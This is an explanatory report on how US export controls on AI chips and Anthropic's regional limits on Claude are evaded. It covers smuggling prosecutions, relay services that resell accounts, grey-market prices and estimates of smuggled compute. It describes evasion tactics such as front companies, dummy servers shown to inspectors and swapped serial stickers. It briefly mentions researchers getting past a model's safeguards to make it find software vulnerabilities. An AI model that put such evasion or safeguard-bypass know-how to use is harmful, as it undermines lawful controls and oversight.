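# Grey-market GPUs and resold AI accounts: how chip export controls are evaded, and how much of the compute gap this closes

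## What the controls forbid, and what they leave open

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, issued the first broad rule in October 2022 and has changed it several times since. Some American AI companies also refuse customers in China under their own policies. To get round these restrictions, smugglers bring chips into China, Chinese firms rent chips in data centres abroad, and resellers sell access to accounts at American AI companies.

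How well evasion works depends on how much of the compute gap it closes. The compute gap is the difference between the AI computing power available to US and Chinese developers, measured either as a stock or as yearly additions. This section starts with the law because some of what people call evasion was legal for most of the period.

### Chips, tokens and units

The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors that do a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. The best known are Nvidia's, which people still call GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Developers need these chips both to train a model and to run it for users, which is called inference. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed and on fast links between chips, since thousands of them work on one model together. Inference depends more on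 how quickly a chip can read its own memory.

Someone without chips can buy access to a finished model instead. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AI companies charge by the token when a customer's software uses a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the software send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. The alternative is a subscription at a flat monthly price, with limits on use. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sells a $200 plan called Max. The same use costs far more at API prices, as Qian (2026) points out in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Resellers make part of their money from that difference.

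Analysts add up chips of different generations by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. They divide each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought 1,495,352 units of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and converts these to 223,658 H100e. That is about 0.15 H100e per chip, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

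That conversion is fair for training but poor for inference. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 at serving a model to users. Any total in H100e is a poor measure of inference capacity, especially when it includes many H20s.

US rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. One important ceiling in the current rules is 21,000 TPP. That equals 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations per second (21,000 ÷ 8), or half as many 16-bit operations. Chips typically run at about half the speed when the numbers are twice as long, so the score is roughly the same whichever speed the maker quotes.

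### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Until October 2022 Chinese firms could freely buy the A100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. BIS then issued the rule that ended these sales. Its later summary in the Federal Register lists new controls on certain advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers, dealings with some companies on the Entity List (a US blacklist of foreign organisations), and some chipmaking items.

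The first chip rule was based on arithmetic performance and the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left arithmetic performance roughly unchanged, and could then legally sell two products in China, the A800 and the H800. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over about a year, according to ChinaTalk. An H800 counts as one full H100-equivalent (H100e), so the rule barely limited the arithmetic performance Chinese customers could buy.

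In October 2023 BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well and set much stricter limits on chips' arithmetic performance. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within those limits and sold it in China until April 2025, when the US government began requiring an export licence for that chip too.

The 2023 revision also covered Chinese companies outside China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the firm itself is in Malaysia or Singapore. The same rule applies to firms from Macau and the other countries in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China.

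**The H200 rule of January 2026.** On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra (2026). Both chips are stronger than anything Chinese firms could legally import before. BIS carried out the decision in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. Previously BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal. It now decides case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, if the applicant meets a list of conditions:

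- shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the exports do not delay US orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment before it leaves;
- the recipient screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network.

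The applicant must also list remote users based in, or owned from, China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.

This opening covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China. A Chinese company that lawfully imports an H200 therefore needs a further licence to sell it to another company in China, and BIS would presumably refuse it. The new policy also does not help a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country.

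A lawful sale also needs import approval from Beijing as well as a US licence. Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China in early March 2026 because it was waiting for that approval, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study of the rule. In mid-March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had its approvals and would resume production.

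**The guidance of May 2026.** In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned firms to a different section of the regulations. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear whether the 2023 requirement, now part of that rule, still applied to foreign subsidiaries.

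On 31 May 2026, BIS responded to exporters' questions by confirming in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement on Chinese-owned firms still applied. Its promise not to enforce covered only the requirements the Diffusion Rule had added, and this one was older. BIS did allow bona fide data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

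Some in Washington did not accept that the requirement had been in force all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Trump officials argued over whether their own policy had left a loophole, and describes an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", that circulated two days before the guidance. On paper, BIS has the better case, because its H200 rule of January 2026, issued during the supposed gap, kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-owned firms outside China. That presumption would make little sense if those exports needed no licence.

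The gap lasted about a year, from May 2025 to May 2026, though Tech Times puts it at nearly 18 months. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* gives almost a year and adds that it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in that time. Anyone who counts chips in South-East Asia has to allow for some that exporters shipped without a licence because they believed, sincerely or because it suited them, that they did not need one.

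### What the AI companies refuse

American AI companies set their own limits on who may use their models, and Anthropic's are the strictest. According to WIRED's report *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, people in China can generally use ChatGPT and other Western tools with a virtual private network (VPN, a service that makes their traffic appear to come from another country), a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment. These are often not enough for Claude. Anthropic closes accounts that it suspects people in China of controlling, and users there frequently complain of sudden suspensions despite these precautions.

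Anthropic restricted access from China in stages, according to Qian. China is not on its list of supported countries, and a new user needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a billing address that matches the card. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic also barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Until then, a Chinese-backed firm in Singapore, for example, could still get API access. The restriction resembles the chip rule on subsidiaries, but BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, while Anthropic adds up ownership shares.

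In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, no other big consumer AI service had gone that far before. Certain uses of the product or warning signs on an account trigger the check, and most users never see it.

People in China get round these limits mainly by paying someone else to hold the account. A relay service, which Chinese users call a "transfer station" (中转站), is a server that forwards customers' requests to an AI model through accounts that aren't their own. Anthropic sees a request from the relay's location and knows nothing about the person who sent it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, WIRED reported that Chinese social media was immediately full of first impressions, despite these limits.

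### The licence requirement on Mythos and Fable

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government treated two AI models much as it treats chips. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

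The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. It had little to do with resellers in China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers' finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one particular company that it now needs a licence for something. The government could use this legal form again. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law, because it targeted the mere use of a model. Export law deals with things that cross a border, or with the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country (a "deemed export"). It is unclear whether Anthropic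 exports anything when a person types a question into Claude and receives an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to an AI model is probably not an export. The user never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), architecture or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government's best counterargument is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If a foreign laboratory can send millions of questions and build a similar model from the answers, access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. The essay responds persuasively that engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules exclude finished programs from their definition of a deemed export.

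A company filed suit on 23 June, but no court had time to settle the point. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter, which covers exports, re-exports, transfers and deemed exports. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW's report on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

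So the licence requirement is gone, but the power behind it, tested or not, remains. The lesson for other countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), is that the United States can withdraw access to a frontier model within days. Export law also has no standing category for model weights. The Diffusion Rule created one, but BIS never enforced it and formally deleted it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

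### Five acts and the rules they break

The law treats smuggled chips, rented chips and resold accounts differently, though news reports tend to group them together. An exporter who breaks US export law can go to prison, while a customer who breaks a company's terms of service usually loses an account. Chinese law does not enforce American licence rules, so China can have a grey market, an open trade that the maker or a foreign government has not authorised.

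The rules on renting chips have changed the most. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms could therefore use chips in data centres abroad without importing them, which is known as remote access, until BIS restricted the larger arrangements in November 2026. BIS has taken a similar view of software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server is generally not an export if they cannot download the program or obtain its code.

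China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most relay services break this rule. Small ones usually go unpunished, though the risk grows with the size of the business. She thinks the Chinese government is not especially keen to keep its developers away from American models.

The table covers each act separately. A reseller who pays for accounts with stolen credit cards, or passes an identity check with forged papers, also commits ordinary crimes.

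| Act | US export law | Chinese law | Company's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling a controlled chip into China | Breach: the export needs a licence that nobody obtained | US licence rules have no force; customs law applies to undeclared imports, and Beijing has made H200 imports subject to approval | Nvidia does not service such chips |
| Buying a controlled chip inside China | Breach if the chip changes hands without a licence; BIS presumes denial, even for an H200 | US licence rules have no force; the grey market operates openly | No service from Nvidia if the chip was smuggled |
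| Renting chips abroad | Outside the rules until November 2026; supplying chips for large-scale rental to Chinese firms now requires a licence | No general ban; rules on sending data abroad limit some uses | Depends on the data centre's contract |
| Using a resold account | Generally no export, on BIS's traditional view; the June 2026 requirement on two models has ended | An unregistered relay service breaks the registration rule; enforcement against small ones is rare | Breach of Anthropic's regional limits |
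| Distilling a US company's model through its API | No specific ban; whether it amounts to an export is unsettled | No specific ban known | Breach where the terms forbid training rival models on the outputs, as Anthropic's do |

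## Tracing a restricted chip from lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Most of Nvidia's data-centre chips reach their users through other companies. A server maker such as Super Micro Computer of San Jose, California, buys the GPUs and builds them into servers, usually eight to a machine. It sells the servers to cloud companies or distributors. Diversion means sending a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country without the required licence. It usually starts with one of these ordinary sales. A front company places the order, the servers go to a transit country, and a broker moves them on to an end user in China.

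Public knowledge of these routes comes mainly from criminal cases, and most of the large ones have not reached a verdict. An indictment gives only the prosecutors' account, which remains unproven until a defendant pleads guilty or is convicted. Press investigations and studies of trade data are further from proof, though they sometimes cover more chips.

### The server maker's sale

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro's servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Taiwan-based manager, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The indictment covers about $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors allege that the servers travelled through Taiwan and South-East Asia, where the defendants' associates repackaged them for China.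 About $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The nominal customer was a company in South-East Asia, identified in the indictment as Company-1. It could not store or use the quantities it was ordering, according to a passage of the indictment quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Brokers working with the defendants allegedly sent most of the servers on to China.

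Before shipping, a seller can check whether the customer has a site that can run the servers. An eight-GPU server of the H100 generation draws about ten kilowatts at full load, so a customer who orders a thousand servers needs roughly ten megawatts of power, plus cooling. A real operator can show a lease and a power contract for a site of that size.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed suspicious purchases. Prosecutors say Liaw, one of the company's most senior people, pressed those who raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). If that is right, he worked against the staff who had seen the warning sign.

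In late February 2025 the company also put a compliance hold on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, but this had limited effect. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked him to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. These details come from Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court papers and agency reports, so they deserve more caution than the charges themselves. They do suggest that a company could, with little effort, look closely at any new customer whose order resembles one it has just refused.

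On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors say has ties to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. He allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. In July 2025, five months after the hold on Megaspeed, Liaw texted him that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation and asked whether he could quickly order 256 servers.

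Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the plea to Thursday, 8 October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

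### Distributors and front companies

In a smaller case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that a false buyer, a company called Janford Realtor, bought GPUs that were bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company had never completed a property deal. Epoch AI lists 400 chips in the case, all A100s. A seller would have had good reason to refuse to sell that many data-centre processors to an estate agency.

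The Earthmade case is harder because the suspected company was itself a distributor and looked like an ordinary one. Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, sold servers and networking equipment to businesses. On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on three counts, as announced in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China, and an FBI official said that he had sold them to the Chinese government, but no court has ruled on the evidence.

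The payments are the clearest sign in the public account. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. A freight company has little use for AI servers, so when it pays for them, the customer is normally someone else. Earthmade's bank was well placed to see this, but the manufacturer dealt only with Earthmade and would have had to ask for proof of the final customer's payment.

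Lui and his associates allegedly gave suppliers the papers they asked for, which named permissible users and destinations. In one order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight.

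A seller can also check who owns a customer. The licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned firms abroad, so a seller who does not know the owner cannot know whether the sale is lawful. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and unclear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia vetted it, according to *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters report. Those look like two of the more useful warning signs in a company that wants to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

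### The transit country

Malaysia and Singapore recur in these cases because, until November 2026, many buyers there needed no licence. In one Los Angeles prosecution the shipments carried labels for one or the other, and the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, EconoTimes reports. A customs officer at the American port had nothing to object to. The offence lay in the second journey, or in what the exporter knew about it. (The Commerce Department has since announced licence requirements for both countries and for Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except where the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.)

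The second journey leaves some traces in trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000, which is close to what Lui allegedly paid for a single server. So most of these shipments were small, and researchers could find them because the chips were identifiable from the paperwork.

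The sum is much smaller than those in the criminal cases. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted 38 times as much in about three weeks. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The method works well for showing that a route exists but poorly for measuring how many chips move along it, because a careful smuggler describes the goods as something else. Vietnam and India are also missing from the list of countries that now need licences.

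Smugglers can disguise the goods before they leave the United States. Houston prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a brand that does not exist. Some of the Super Micro equipment allegedly travelled its last leg in unmarked boxes. By then the seller cannot see the goods unless it asks the buyer to show them at their declared address.

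In these cases, Taiwan is both a base for server makers and a transit point. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a northern port city, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, according to EconoTimes. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would be 592 chips at eight GPUs per server. They do not allege that the other 56 did. Press accounts disagree about who the defendants are, so the count of nine is provisional. EconoTimes reports no convictions.

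### Inspections after delivery

Sellers and governments can visit a customer and count the machines, but the Super Micro case shows how far an organised buyer may go to deceive them. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the customer's premises. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was allegedly staying with a buyer in South-East Asia.

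A US government inspection followed in December. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors have a recording from 18 December 2025, the eve of the visit, that shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and swap them. They say Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Fortune (2026) describes a warehouse with thousands of fake servers.

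Counting boxes and stickers therefore gives weak evidence. An inspector learns much more by switching on a random selection of machines and reading the serial number stored in each chip, since a dummy cannot run and a new sticker does not change the stored number. Even this check only shows what was there that day. Remote location checks, covered in a later section, are an attempt to verify where chips are over a longer period.

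A large order can also trigger an inspection. Epoch AI cites a press account of a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that Nvidia staff had to check in person that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the 2,400 chips in its list of diversions, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

### Megaspeed

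Megaspeed is the largest case by number of chips and the hardest to judge. The company, founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued the equipment across Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. That comparison leaves about 50,000, more than a third of the total, unaccounted for.

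Such a gap can arise innocently if servers are in storage, in transit or in a building the inspectors did not visit. Epoch AI therefore included zero diverted chips in its range of estimates for Megaspeed. For the Super Micro case, where it could draw on an indictment, it assumed that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had cut off Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes during Nvidia's checks (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). After the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, such a refusal should be treated as a serious warning sign, even though a customer may have innocent reasons to keep a crate sealed.

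The US Commerce Department opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it demanded Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over and began a criminal investigation. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the joint statement by the two departments that gives this timeline.

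The same report includes a less flattering account from the New York Times, in which Commerce stopped its inquiry and passed it on after Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators and told them that senior department officials agreed. Commerce officials deny that any senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered with the case.

The date of Nvidia's block also matters because it determines how long sales could continue. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025 and immediately told Jensen Huang, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), a reading of the interview transcript. Nobody has publicly explained the four-month difference.

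The case became a political scandal in November 2026. US officials accuse Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

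Jensen Huang defended Nvidia by testifying that diversion is hard to control because the leak probably comes from the company's "customer's customer's customer", as quoted by Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This fairly describes the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, in which Nvidia sold to a server maker and the diversion began one or two sales later. It fits Megaspeed badly because, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed bought its hardware from a server maker called Aivres and from Nvidia directly.

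The December indictment is the first official link between Megaspeed and smuggling. Prosecutors allege that the company presents itself as a lawful cloud provider while helping to move Nvidia's technology to China, Gulf News reports. They have not charged Megaspeed. Days before the indictment, Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence of such diversion.

The indictment does not explain the missing 50,000 GPUs. It concerns Super Micro servers that other companies ordered on Megaspeed's behalf, while the missing GPUs were in hardware that Megaspeed imported under its own name. In April 2026, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as different firms and added their chips together. Prosecutors have since tied Megaspeed to the Super Micro defendants, so adding the two cases without checking for overlap could count some servers twice.

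### How much a court has established

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion sold to a pass-through company, of which prosecutors specify $510 million sent to China | Guilty plea by Sun; charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao |
| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 GPUs imported, about 86,000 located | Allegation; company not charged; criminal investigation open |
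| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | Charges against the owner |
| Keelung | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Charges against nine people, by EconoTimes' count |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Federal prosecution |

Hao Global is the only row in which an admission covers a definite number of chips. Epoch AI notes that, according to the plea deal, those 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Sun's plea matters more in one respect, because it confirms that a conspiracy to export Super Micro's servers existed and gives prosecutors a witness against the others, since he must provide information and testimony if they ask. But it does not establish that $2.5 billion of servers reached China. A judge will sentence him in September 2027.

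Enforcement totals vary with what people count. The joint statement of November 2026 lists six investigations and 17 defendants under the Trump administration. EconoTimes counts five prosecutions and 14 defendants, with several guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Reported dates also vary. China Economic Review reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October, whereas EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November.

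The cases also become public long after the shipments. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the indictment came in September 2026, too late to be included in Epoch AI's April 2026 list of cases.

### Buying inside China

Once a chip is in China, it is traded fairly openly because, as Epoch AI notes, selling controlled chips there is not illegal. A Chinese company that buys a smuggled server from a domestic dealer therefore runs little legal risk at home, though it could face American sanctions or receive poor-quality goods.

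The trade is open, so reporters can study it. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

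The market grew sharply in 2025. Chinese buyers lost the best Nvidia chip they could legally import that April, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips over the next three months, with one seller accounting for almost $400 million. Buyers moved from the H20 to the much stronger B200, a banned chip from the generation after the H100. The newspaper's reporters found that the B200 was both the most sought-after model and the easiest to find.

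C4ADS found in Chinese government procurement records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger systems bought under contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers lacked Nvidia's credentials. Checking a list of authorised dealers would have revealed this, but the buyers had no reason to do so. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

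Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. The figure is close to useless as a measure of volume, since it covers only six months of contracts that named the chip. It is better evidence of attitudes, because public institutions named banned products in official records, which suggests that they expected no trouble from their own authorities.

### What buyers pay

Epoch AI puts resale prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It lists both the manufacturer's value and the resale price for two deals. In one, about 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In the other, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for more than $103 million, slightly over double. The resale price in both deals, and in the $120 million order for the appliance maker, was about $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. These are press figures, some of which Epoch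 AI converted itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

At 1.5 times the normal price, a company gets two thirds as many chips for its money, and at double the price it gets half. A developer with enough cash can still pay that premium. If smuggled chips were very scarce, well-funded Chinese companies would probably have bid the price much higher than double.

Low rental prices inside China are weak evidence that banned chips were plentiful there. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American ones charged about $10. But Chinese firms had legally bought A100s in large numbers before the first rule took effect, so the cheap A100s in 2024 may have been old lawful stock that nobody wanted for training any more. Rents for H100s or B200s would be a better test.

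### Repair and large clusters

Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so the buyer bears the cost when one fails. Independent firms have started repairing them instead. Reuters found about a dozen such specialists in China in July 2025, and one said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Nvidia told Reuters that restricted products were not workable without its approved hardware, software and support. The repair trade is good evidence against the strong version of that claim, because it shows that independent mechanics can keep ageing chips running. The amount of work they have suggests that customers find the repairs worth paying for.

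Poor support does the most harm in large training runs, because a single failure can stop thousands of GPUs until engineers replace the part or route around it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and GPU faults were the biggest cause. Meta could get help from Nvidia and spare parts under warranty, but a Chinese operator with smuggled hardware has to buy spares in advance at grey-market prices or wait for a repair shop.

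Small orders also make it harder to build a large training cluster. An order of 200 or 300 GPUs fills 25 to 38 eight-GPU servers. A developer who wants a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need more than 33 such orders, from dealers whose stock may differ in chip generation and server design, and would also have to find matching network equipment. Small orders suit inference much better, because many large models can each run on a single server, and the other servers keep working if one fails.

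Diverting whole servers from the manufacturer removes much of this difficulty, since the machines arrive new, complete and in matching batches. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case bought about 80,000 GPUs. At the same average price, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would have held about 16,000 GPUs, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Half or more of them may have been B200s. Prosecutors say several brokers handled the onward shipments, and there is no public evidence of whether the servers ended up in one data centre or several.

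## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI added up the known smuggling cases for 2024 and 2025 and reached about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Because that total leaves out smuggling that nobody noticed, Epoch AI also estimated how much had been missed. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

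Smuggled chips are diverted from lawful supply chains abroad and then reach users in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from diversion abroad and once from resale in China. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

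### From known diversion to a total

Two cases account for most of the chips counted as allegedly diverted. Epoch AI assumes that half of the roughly 80,000 GPUs in the Super Micro case were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 141,000 H100e. It assumes that 80% of the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed were B200s, for a total of 111,000 H100e. The other ten cases add about 30,000 H100e combined.

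Epoch AI first reduces these figures, since some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that the allegations as a whole are about 80% accurate. To account for undiscovered smuggling, it then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have found, which it estimates at about 25%.

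A simplified version of the calculation, with one middle value for each input, goes like this:

- 75% of Super Micro's 141,000 H100e is about 106,000.
- Half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is about 55,000.
- With the 30,000 from the other cases, the sum is about 191,000.
- At 80% accuracy, 153,000 of those really were smuggled into China.
- If that is 25% of the total, the total is about 610,000.

The table repeats the last step with other detection rates, and with other assumptions about Megaspeed.

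| Detection rate | None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 434,000 | 612,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 181,000 | 255,000 | 329,000 |
| 80% | 136,000 | 191,000 | 247,000 |

Epoch AI's own simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this method, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle column covers almost the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

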